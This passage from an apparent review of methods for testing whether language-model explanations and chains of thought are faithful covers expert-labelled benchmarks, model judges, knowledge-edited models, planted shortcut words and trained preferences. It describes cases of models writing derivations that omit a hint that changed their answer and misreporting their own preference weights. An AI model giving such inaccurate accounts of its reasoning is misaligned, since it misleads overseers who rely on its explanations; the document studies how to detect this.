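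An independent test nevertheless supports the judges' lead. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports results for a GPT-4o-mini judge with a newly written prompt. The judge read the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer, and gave each chain a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Its AUROC was 0.782 on the 1,303 chains in the public data, compared with 0.703 for treating wrong answers as suspicious. None of the study's other signals beat this baseline. The judge was much better at finding unfaithful chains among correct answers (0.830) than among wrong ones (0.679).

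### What agreement between readers shows

The experts saw the question, the chain and the answer, but not the model's computation. High agreement shows that two people who had discussed the criteria read the chains in the same way, but both could still be wrong. For example, Claude's unfaithful account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 shows none of the eight signs, so both experts would probably call it faithful.

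The labels are also less stable than the kappa suggests. In the paper's counts, 23% of the correct answers had unfaithful chains, but in the public data that *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* examined, the share is 14% (107 of 789). The two versions may not contain exactly the same chains, and the earlier labels are no longer available for comparison, but this is a large change for labels used as ground truth. In the newer version, 340 of 1,303 chains are unfaithful, so flagging every chain as unfaithful would give an F1 of 0.41, down from 0.50 in the earlier version.

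Model judges may do well on this benchmark partly because they follow criteria similar to the experts'. The experts' instructions define unfaithfulness as post-hoc rationalisation or a spurious chain with gaps, contradictions or missing steps. Shen and colleagues' evaluation prompt for a language model judge defines the same two causes in similar terms and tells the judge to look for sudden changes of conclusion and hidden steps. A judge can therefore match the labels by applying similar rules to the same text, whether or not those rules identify how the model being judged reached its answer.

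This would also explain why the whole-chain judge did better than the step judge. Shen and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that reasoning errors differ from unfaithfulness. But the experts looked for the signs in their guidelines, while the step judge looks for errors, so the step judge would have done worse even if those signs had nothing to do with the model's computation. The newly written prompt in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* makes it less likely that shared wording explains the judges' success, but the circularity remains because that judge also saw only the text.

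Knowing whether an answer was right may also have influenced the experts' labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* says it is plausible that the experts had this information when they judged the chains. If so, they may have read the reasoning behind wrong answers more critically, which would help explain why 69% of the unfaithful chains in the public data come with wrong answers.

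Detectors that rely on other evidence are at a disadvantage under these labels. On the public data, one of the benchmark's deletion scores had an AUROC of only 0.349, because answers depended more on the individual steps in chains labelled unfaithful than in chains labelled faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* plausibly suggests that a model that can really solve a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. The paper concludes that deletion scores should not serve as ground truth unless validated against human labels. But the human labels need validation too, and the disagreement alone does not show which measure is wrong.

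A detector based on the model's internal computation faces the same difficulty. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), from the group behind FaithCoT-Bench, traces computations inside Llama 3.1-8B, but its evaluation still uses the human labels. If the tracing correctly showed that a polished chain had nothing to do with the answer, but the experts had labelled it faithful, the evaluation would count the correct detection as an error.

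Judges may also lose their lead on other data. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares detectors on FaithCoT-Bench and a second benchmark called BonaFide. Methods based on output probabilities did better there than methods based on the text, with a balanced accuracy of 0.610 against 0.533. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful cases, so guessing gives 0.5.)

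### Do visible signs reveal the process?

Shen and colleagues defend the labels by arguing that unfaithfulness often leaves visible traces in the text, which can stand in for the unobservable reasoning. They leave it to future work to check whether these traces match the model's actual decision process, using causal tests and studies of its internal activations.

Labels based on reading a chain of thought are easiest to defend when the chain contradicts its answer. If a chain argues for A and then ends with B, the written steps do not account for the answer, and something that influenced it is probably missing. A fluent justification can also omit an influence, but it contains no contradiction to reveal the omission. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* gives an example in which Llama 3.1-8B got an algebra problem wrong, then received a hint and wrote a coherent derivation of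 the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Experts who saw only that derivation would have had no reason to suspect it.

The same paper also gives some evidence that the labels reflect more than style. The researchers took maths problems that Llama had answered incorrectly, asked each one again with a hint giving the correct answer, and kept 185 chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish these chains from ones in which the model had solved the problem without help.

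On Llama's wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench, the probe separated the chains labelled unfaithful from those labelled faithful with an average AUROC of 0.616. Neither a probe trained only on the questions nor a classifier trained on the text of the chains could do this. So the experts' labels seem to have something in common with cases where a hint changed the answer.

But the connection is weak. The probe did not clearly work on Llama's correct answers, and the equivalent probe for Qwen did no better than chance on its wrong answers. Llama also solved 59% of the 185 problems on another attempt without a hint, so some of the switches were probably accidental.

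Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use FaithCoT-Bench in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, but they aim only for what they call observable faithfulness, where the reasoning is valid, supported by evidence and consistent with the answer. Experts can reasonably judge this from the text. The researchers distinguish it from causal faithfulness, where the chain reflects the computation that caused the answer.

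### Planting the fault

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' impressions by creating the faults themselves. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 model-written solutions to maths problems in which human labellers had approved every step. For one test, they had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". For another, they deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps.

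Three models served as judges. They first assessed a single step given the steps before it, then searched a whole solution for the fault. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Original steps flagged | Altered solutions flagged | Original solutions flagged | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
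| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges caught most of the planted faults, but they also reported faults in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions. If one solution in ten contained a fault, o4-mini would flag about 46 of every 100 solutions, and only about nine of those would be faulty.

The judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. With 70% of the middle steps gone, their completeness scores still averaged between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4. If judges have the same weakness on FaithCoT-Bench, they will miss some cases of step skipping, the most common sign of unfaithfulness in that benchmark.

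The positions of the changes in C²-Faith are known for certain, but some of the labels are less certain. The reference scores for completeness came from GPT-4.1, which had access to the full solution and the deleted steps. A rewritten step may also be less clearly wrong than intended. For example, one listed edit changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true and is an error only if the solution needs 5!. Most of the rewrites seem to be real errors, since all three judges caught 80% of them.

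Even when a label of this kind is certain, it concerns whether the argument is valid, and Mittal and Arike say that their benchmark, C²-Faith, differs from FaithCoT-Bench in this respect. The altered solutions are not reports of how any model reached an answer, because the fault was added afterwards. If a model did subtract 19x by mistake and its chain of thought faithfully reported the subtraction, a judge that followed C²-Faith's rules would still flag it.

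## Known reasons through edited facts

Researchers need to know a model's actual reason to label an explanation as faithful or unfaithful without relying on how it reads. They can supply that reason by changing a fact the model relies on. A good faithfulness metric should then score an explanation that cites the new fact higher than one that cites a different fact. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, EMNLP 2025) applies this idea to written explanations, using a scoring method from earlier work on highlights.

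### Random highlights as the unfaithful half

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) starts from metrics that contradict each other. The researchers used four methods to highlight words in the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's highlight ranked last by sufficiency but first by the share of top-scoring words that researchers must delete before the model changes its decision.

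To find out which metrics to trust, they introduced diagnosticity, the pairwise measure described earlier, and defined it as a probability:

*D*(*F*) = *P*(*F* scores *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Here *F* is the metric, and *u* and *v* are two explanations of the same prediction. The definition requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, which is hard to establish without a trusted metric. Chan and colleagues therefore use pairs in which *u* is very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if this probability is above 1 − *ε* for every pair, the measured diagnosticity is within *ε* of the true value.

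In each pair, the unfaithful explanation gave every word a random score between 0 and 1. The other explanation came from LIME, a gradient method or word omission, which deletes each word in turn. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency performed best overall, with high diagnosticity and little computation. Metrics that only record whether the decision changes performed worst.

Part of this result may come from a shared method, as with LIME's high scores on ERASER, because word omission and comprehensiveness both rely on deletion. Random scores are also a weak baseline, and a metric that distinguishes LIME from them might not distinguish a good highlight from a slightly misleading one.

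A faithful written explanation would be even easier to distinguish from random text. If the unfaithful explanation in a pair read "No, because seven under lamp", a metric could give it a low score simply because it makes no sense. A fluent sentence on an unrelated subject would be little better, since a metric could pass the test by detecting irrelevance.

### Two models with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava's method, which they call Causal Diagnosticity, makes both explanations fluent and relevant. One of their examples works as follows:

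1. Make two edited versions of a model. In one, Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other, she is a lawyer.
2. Ask whether Rihanna is a singer. Both versions should answer "No", but for different reasons.
3. Pair the explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" with "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
4. Use the metric to score both explanations for the first version. The metric passes if the "researcher" explanation gets the higher score.

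The two explanations differ in one word and support the same answer. Both are false about the real Rihanna, so neither is clearly more plausible. The "lawyer" explanation is unfaithful only because the first version of the model has a different fact.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over all pairs:

*D*(*F*) = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *d*

Here *N* is the number of pairs. For each pair, *d* is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 if the unfaithful explanation scores higher.

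The benchmark has four tasks.

| Task | Example question | First version's fact | Second version's fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | The capital of France is Lyon | The capital of France is Paris |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple is a fruit, dog is an animal | Apple is an animal, dog is a fruit |
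| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has seven? | Baldwin has three | Baldwin has four |

The analogy task differs slightly because both versions contain the fact that Paris is a city in France, so an explanation based on cities could be faithful to either. Only the version with Lyon as the capital can be used for the test, because the city explanation is faithful to that version and an explanation that calls Paris the capital is not.

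The analogy and counting tasks have 1,000 questions each, and the multi-hop task has 200, adapted from StrategyQA. GPT-4o wrote the altered facts and explanations for the multi-hop task, and the researchers checked them by hand.

*Knowledge editing* changes what a model treats as true, and Zaman and Srivastava use two methods. *In-context editing* adds a line such as "New Fact: Rihanna is a lawyer" to the prompt and tells the model to use it. MEMIT changes the weights in layers that store facts, so the prompt can stay the same. MEMIT couldn't be used for the multi-hop task because it requires each fact to consist of a subject, a relation and an object. The main results use in-context editing.

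### How much a tie should count

Suppose a metric scores 100 pairs of explanations. It scores the faithful explanation higher in 30 pairs, the unfaithful one higher in 10, and both the same in 60. If ties count as failures, the metric's diagnosticity is 0.30, which looks much worse than guessing. If each tie counts as half a success, its diagnosticity is (30 + 30) ÷ 100, or 0.60.

Half credit for ties is the better rule for comparing a metric with chance, because a metric that gives every explanation the same score then gets 0.50. A metric that picks at random also gets 0.50, but it is wrong half the time, while the first metric only ties. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would distinguish the two and make older results easier to interpret. For example, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for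 a standard comprehensiveness score and 0.529 for a modified one. If ties counted as failures, the lower figure could reflect wrong choices, ties or both.

The first version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper, from February 2025, counted ties as failures and reported that all the metrics it tested often failed to beat a random baseline. The version published at EMNLP counts each tie as half a success and ranks the filler test first overall.

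For metrics with only two possible scores, comparing the two versions shows how common ties were. The yes-or-no filler test, which checks only whether the answer changes when dots replace the explanation, had a diagnosticity of 0.008 on fact-checking in the first version and 0.500 in the second. If the verdicts stayed the same, about 98% of pairs were ties, and the rest split evenly between right and wrong. This many ties is unsurprising because the model receives almost the same text each time once dots replace both explanations, so its answer will usually change in both cases or in neither.

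The published version also changed how it scores a corruption's effect on the model's confidence. The first version counted either a rise or a fall as a sign of faithfulness, but the published version credits only a fall. For Gemma 2 9B, the filler test's score on fact-checking went from 0.280 to 0.893. Half credit for ties would have raised the score to at most 0.64, even if every pair the test had not won was a tie. Zaman and Srivastava note that the direction of the change in confidence matters a great deal, but comparing the two versions does not separate its effect from that of the tie rule.

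### Results for the metrics

The table gives the published scores for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. It leaves out the analogy task, whose labels are unreliable. Simulatability applies to explanations given after the answer, and the other rows apply to chains of thought.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
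| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Added mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrase | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

CC-SHAP, which a later section covers, compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. The filler test scores highest in every column, though only by a small margin for Qwen on object counting. Zaman and Srivastava report that no other metric significantly beat guessing on multi-hop questions. That is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.658 they give for a version of CC-SHAP designed for explanations given after the answer.

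The four corruption metrics in the table measure changes in confidence. Zaman and Srivastava also tested yes-or-no versions on Qwen, with these results on fact-checking:

| Metric | Yes-or-no score | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.500 | 0.828 |
| Early answering | 0.496 | 0.756 |
| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.534 |
| Paraphrase | 0.571 | 0.556 |

Across the four tasks, the continuous version did better in 12 of 16 comparisons. It can separate two explanations even when neither corruption changes the answer, for example if confidence falls by 20 points in one case and by 5 in the other. But it also separates pairs by very small differences, some of which may be noise. For paraphrasing on the counting task, the continuous version did worse, at 0.425 against 0.531.

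A continuous metric can rank every pair of explanations correctly and still be unreliable for judging a single explanation. Suppose the faithful and unfaithful explanations score 0.9 and 0.8 on one question, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. Diagnosticity is 1 because the faithful explanation scores higher in both pairs. But no cut-off separates faithful from unfaithful explanations, since the unfaithful one on the first question scores higher than the faithful one on the second. Deciding whether to trust a single explanation requires a usable cut-off, and diagnosticity does not measure whether one exists.

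The ranking was also less stable on other models. With instruction-tuned Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the filler test scored 0.578, 0.692 and 0.538 on fact-checking. Paraphrasing scored higher on the largest model, at 0.758. On object counting, the filler test scored 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903, although the paper's text says the test gets worse on that task as models get larger.

A different kind of test also casts doubt on metrics that remove the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models and assumes that the one that states its influences more often is more faithful. Removing the chain of thought changed that model's output less, so the removal metric ranked it as less faithful, contrary to that assumption. This is weak evidence against the filler test, because the expected ranking depends on another proxy, and a metric that misranks models may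 still correctly rank two explanations from the same model.

### Sensitivity to the form of corruption

Zaman and Srivastava's standard filler test replaces every character with three dots, so a long explanation becomes a very long row of dots. When they replaced the whole explanation with a single "..." instead, the score on fact-checking rose from 0.828 to 0.948 for Qwen and from 0.893 to 0.928 for Gemma. On multi-hop questions, Gemma's score rose from 0.585 to 0.765. Using stars, dashes or other symbols instead of dots made little difference.

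They suggest that the shorter filler works better because it is more natural. There is a simpler explanation. The metric subtracts the model's confidence after the corruption from its confidence before:

score = confidence with the explanation − confidence with the filler

Suppose the model's confidence in "No" is 0.96 with the faithful explanation, 0.90 with the unfaithful one and 0.40 with the filler text "...". Subtracting 0.40 from each gives scores of 0.56 and 0.50. Because the same amount is subtracted from both, it cannot affect which is higher. As long as both explanations lead to the same answer, the one that makes the model more confident scores higher on the single-filler test.

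This would explain why the choice of symbol hardly matters. All five symbols gave the same score, 0.948, for Qwen on fact-checking. It could also explain why the standard version does worse, since two explanations of different lengths become different numbers of dots, which adds noise.

It also changes what the filler test's success shows. In this benchmark, the unfaithful explanation contradicts a fact in the prompt, which may make the model less confident. The test can detect that drop in confidence without measuring whether the model relied on the explanation. A useful baseline would be the model's confidence with each explanation left intact. If this baseline did as well as the filler test, the benchmark would offer no evidence that replacing the explanation with dots adds anything.

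Early answering is also sensitive to where the explanation is cut. It keeps only the first third of the characters, which can split a word. In one example, the prompt contains the altered fact that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question is whether he plays baseball. With the full explanation, the model gave "No" a probability of 0.96. With the explanation cut to "Satchel Paige profess", the probability fell to 0.05. The prompt still said that Paige plays hurling, so the model still had access to the reason, and the broken sentence probably caused the drop. Cutting explanations at more natural places narrowed the difference between the two models on three tasks but widened it on analogies.

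The added-mistakes test also differs from the one Lanham and colleagues designed, in which the model rewrites everything after the mistake. In this version, a small helper model replaces one word with its opposite, and in the published example the rest of the explanation stays the same. The helper turned "Tokyo is a city in Japan" into "Tokyo is a city in desert". Low scores for this version are therefore not good evidence against the original test.

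### Whether the edits worked

The labels are right only if each edited model uses its new fact. If a model ignores the edit, the explanation labelled faithful may not give the model's reason.

Errors in the labels pull a good metric's score towards 0.5. Suppose a metric picks the truly faithful explanation 90% of the time, but failed edits have reversed the labels on 30% of pairs. Its measured diagnosticity is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. If half the labels are reversed, every metric scores 0.5.

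Zaman and Srivastava's manipulation check uses perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts better. An edited model should give lower perplexity to the explanation that matches its new fact than to the other one. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs and a smaller majority of multi-hop and counting pairs, but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that the new facts in the analogy task conflicted with well-known ones, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They call the analogy results unreliable, and these include the two most striking scores in their main results, 0.939 and 0.898 for CC-SHAP on Gemma.

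MEMIT passed the check more often than in-context editing on analogies and object counting, but much less often on fact-checking. The filler test's score on fact-checking was 0.498 with MEMIT and 0.828 with in-context editing. The lower score may reflect failed edits, so it doesn't show that the filler test is unsuitable for models with altered weights.

Passing the check does not prove that the edit worked either. With in-context editing, the prompt contains "Rihanna is a lawyer", so an explanation that repeats those words will be easier to predict even if the model did not use the fact to answer the question. Conversely, "The capital of France is Paris" is so common that it may remain predictable even if the edit worked.

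The check can also serve as a faithfulness metric that favours predictable text. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation has lower perplexity. On fact-checking, this share is close to 1.0, higher than the standard filler test's score for either model, but perplexity was one of the weakest detectors on FaithCoT-Bench. It probably succeeds on fact-checking because the explanations repeat the edited fact, and a metric for ordinary explanations could not rely on such repetition.

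A model's answers show whether an edit took effect more clearly on some tasks than on others. Without an edit, a competent model would answer that Rihanna is a singer, so a change to "No" suggests that the new fact took effect. On the other three tasks, the correct answer stays the same after the edit. For example, a model that did not use the new number of children could still answer that Baldwin has fewer than Eastwood. A stronger check would add a second question whose answer depends on the edit, such as how many children Baldwin has. Even then, the model might use the fact for one question and not the other. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their benchmark assumes edits carry over to new questions, and that building tests for this was beyond the scope of their study.

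An edit can also take effect without producing the intended answer. One multi-hop question asks whether P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book was *The Hunger Games*. The prompt gives 1978 as the year he died and 2008 as the year the book came out. The explanation uses these dates to argue for "no", but the model chose "yes" with a probability of 0.59, so the explanation is not a faithful account of why the model gave that answer. The paper describes no step that removes such cases.

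### Explanations written for the test

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava generated the explanations from the edited facts instead of having the models write them, because a model's own explanation may not mention the fact that distinguishes the two versions. If the explanations did not differ on that fact, there would be no clear way to label one faithful and the other unfaithful.

They also ran the tests with explanations that Qwen wrote itself. The table shows how the filler test did under all three arrangements.

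| Edit and explanation | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in prompt, generated from the edit | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| MEMIT, generated from the edit | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | – |
| Fact in prompt, written by Qwen | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

With Qwen's own explanations, the filler test was close to chance on every task, and paraphrasing ranked first overall. Zaman and Srivastava report that the difference between the two kinds of explanation was not statistically significant across the metrics. They conclude that generated explanations are a strong alternative because they are consistent and take few resources to produce. But on the task where the edits worked best, their leading metric fell from 0.828 to 0.485, a drop that is not visible in the average.

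The drop may occur because the filler test works only on short explanations that state the key fact directly, or because the labels are less accurate for explanations the model wrote. Zaman and Srivastava found that Qwen's explanations often failed to reflect the edits on analogies and object counting, which supports the second cause for those tasks. They report no such problem on fact-checking. The filler test's lead has been shown only for explanations written for the benchmark. Testing whether it holds for the model's own explanations would require checking each one for the edited fact and repeating the comparison on those that mention it.

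### Metrics that the pairs cannot test

The method works only for metrics that can score an explanation supplied from outside. Atanasova and colleagues' word-insertion test cannot score a fixed pair because it requires the model to write a new explanation after each change to the input. The first version of the benchmark still included a form of this test, which scored 0.000 on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava left the test out of the published version and explained why the pairs do not suit it.

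The method also can only test metrics that score each explanation separately, which rules out Siegel and colleagues' correlation because they calculate it over a whole dataset. It can't test cue tests either, because its prompts contain edited facts instead of cues. FUR, the unlearning method, could score a supplied chain, but in-context editing would be a poor way to test it. If the prompt still includes the statement that Rihanna is a lawyer, removing that fact from the model's weights may not change its answer.

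Simulatability meets the formal requirements, but the version in this benchmark had little chance of succeeding. The simulator, Llama 3.2 3B, receives an explanation and predicts the model's answer to the same question. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they usually lead to the same prediction, and nearly every pair is a tie. The tests in which simulators predict answers to a different question would avoid this problem. For example, if the follow-up question were whether Rihanna has a law degree, the "lawyer" and "researcher" explanations should lead to different predictions, and only one would fit the edited model.

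## Known reasons through trained or built-in rules

An edited fact may fail to take effect because it conflicts with what the model has already learned about Paris or Rihanna. Researchers can avoid this conflict by inventing a rule and training a model to follow it, or by building the rule directly into the model's weights. The more they control the model, the better they know why it answers as it does, but the models they control most completely cannot write explanations.

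### A shortcut planted in the training data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested highlight methods on models that had learned an artificial rule. They took film reviews and online comments with two possible labels, such as positive and negative. They inserted two invented words, #0 and #1, into copies of some examples and made the labels of those copies depend only on the invented words. If a model trained on this data relies on the invented words, a faithful highlight method should rank them first.

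The rule has three versions. In the simplest, a single word, #0 or #1, determines the label. In the second, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special word is also present. In the third, #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. The two-word versions imitate shortcuts that real models learn, such as relying on "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little.

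For their manipulation check, Bastings and colleagues used a test set in which every example contained the shortcut. Models trained with the shortcut labelled at least 99.7% of these examples correctly. Models trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly, so the rest of the text gave no useful clue to the label. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the models could still do their original task.

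Each method's score is its precision, the share of its top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. If the shortcut has two words and the method's top two include only one of them, precision is 0.5. The table shows results on short film reviews for BERT, which is a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), and for an LSTM, an older type that reads text word by word.

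| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

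The first two rows use the same gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's gradient is also a list. The first method combines the sizes of the numbers in the gradient, while the second averages them, so positive and negative values can cancel out. This small difference determines whether the method finds the shortcut in BERT almost every time or less than half the time.

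Gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the numbers that represent the word, was the best of the four on the LSTM's ordered pairs and the worst on BERT's. Its success with simple shortcuts also did not reliably predict success with harder ones. With the LSTM, it found the single word every time on all three datasets, but its precision for a word in context fell to 0.35 on long film reviews. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable, but the differences described here are large.

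On BERT, the gradient's size also did better than LIME, even though LIME had beaten gradients on ERASER. The two benchmarks used different data, but the reversal fits the suspicion that deletion scores favour methods like LIME.

### Other features the model may use

DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its catalogue of evaluation methods that benchmarks of this kind rest on the assumption that a model with accurate predictions uses the intended reason.

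The assumption looks safe for the single-word shortcut. The model may still give some weight to "dull" or "witty", but the invented word almost always outweighs them. The score depends only on whether the shortcut ranks first, so ranking "dull" second does not lower a method's score. Bastings and colleagues also tried examples in which the shortcut contradicted the review's original label and found very similar results.

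The check is weaker for the two-word shortcuts because every example in the test set contains both words. A model that followed #0 or #1 and ignored the context word would also label everything correctly. Bastings and colleagues inserted one of the two words alone into some ordinary training examples, which should discourage this, but their accuracy check does not show whether it worked. Highlighting only #1 would be faithful to such a model, yet it would get a precision of 0.5.

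The LSTM's gradient scores of 0.50 and 0.51 are what a method would get by finding one word of each pair. The scores are probably due to the gradient method and not the model, because gradient times input found both words much more often in the same model. Testing the model on examples with only one of the words would show whether it needs both.

### Training a model to have random preferences

A highlight can show that a word mattered but not how the model used it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can describe a more detailed rule. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each character chose the one with the higher score:

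score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅

Here each *a* is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that attributes in different units are comparable, and each *w* is a random preference weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the preference weights. Plunkett and colleagues then compared three sets of weights:

- *Target weights* generated the choices in the training data.
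- *Behavioural weights* are those that best fit the trained model's choices between new options. Plunkett and colleagues call them learned weights and estimate them with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a formula to choices between two options.
- *Reported weights* are the numbers the model gives when asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, averaged over ten prompts.

The invented example below has Jason Bourne, one of the characters, choosing a vacuum system.

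| Attribute | Target | Behavioural | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Noise | −40 | −50 | 10 |
| Dirt capacity | −60 | 20 | 30 |
| Hose reach | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Filtration | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Training was meant to make the model prefer a small dirt container, but its choices favour a large one, perhaps because most people would prefer that. The weight of 30 that the model reports is therefore reasonably faithful to a preference that training failed to remove. The weight it reports for noise is unfaithful, because the model avoids noisy systems but reports a slight liking for them.

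Suppose system A is stronger than system B by 0.3 on the rescaled range and louder by 0.5, and they are otherwise equal. Under the target weights, A scores 4 points higher than B (80 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.5). Under the behavioural weights, B scores 4 points higher, and under the reported weights, A scores 23 points higher. Anyone who relied on the reported weights would make the wrong prediction for this pair. Yet the correlation between the reported and behavioural weights is 0.89, higher than the 0.83 between the behavioural and target weights.

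In the experiment, the correlation between target and behavioural weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked. The correlation between behavioural and reported weights was 0.54 and 0.50 respectively, so the reports accounted for 25% to 30% of the variation in the behavioural weights. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, since behavioural weights estimated from 50 choices are imprecise.

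The models could not have achieved this agreement through common sense, because a character was as likely to want a noisy vacuum as a quiet one. They also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which were not in the prompt when they reported the weights. As a control, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models without the preference training to report weights for the same characters. These reports barely correlated with the trained models' behavioural weights (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o mini).

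Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the target weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and behavioural weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. It also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This last result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because these preferences were not random, so a model could partly guess them from common sense.

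### Stored self-descriptions

A model can report its reasons accurately without drawing on the process that makes its choices. While learning to choose quiet vacuums for Bourne, it might separately learn that "Bourne dislikes noise" and repeat this when asked. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out inference from the prompt, but note that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that the models introspect.

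The difference would matter if the preference later changed. Further training might make the model choose noisy vacuums without updating the stored fact, and its report would then be wrong.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the model for the source of the reports. They use "faithfulness" for the agreement between reported and behavioural weights, a narrower definition than Jacovi and Goldberg's, and "grounding" for the further condition that the report arises from the process it describes.

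They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on choices in the same way and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, its behavioural weights correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with its behavioural weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report its preferences accurately without any training on reports.

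Atkinson and colleagues used the two stages to make 32 pairs of models, training both versions of Qwen on the choices of one new character. Both models in a pair made choices that closely followed the target weights, but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

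This suggests the accurate reports share some of their causes with the choices. However, the models in each pair also differ in how much earlier training they had, which could affect the similarity for other reasons. Comparing characters within one model avoids this problem, and there the correlation between similarity and accurate reporting was only 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.38. Atkinson and colleagues treat that result as preliminary evidence of a link. They also say their measure can distinguish groups of models but cannot be used to judge a single one. A model that reports accurately but has low similarity might be what they call a correct confabulator, which gives the right weights through a process unrelated to the one that produces its choices.

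Whether a report is labeled unfaithful also depends on how the researchers ask for it. When they let the early version of Qwen3-32B reason before reporting, its reports were much more accurate, although they tried this on only one training run.

Pairs of models that make similar choices but report different weights could be useful for testing faithfulness metrics. They would be a poor test of simulatability, because the label records how well the report matches the model's choices. A simulator that applied the reported weights would predict those choices better from the accurate report almost by definition.

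### A function and the mechanism that computes it

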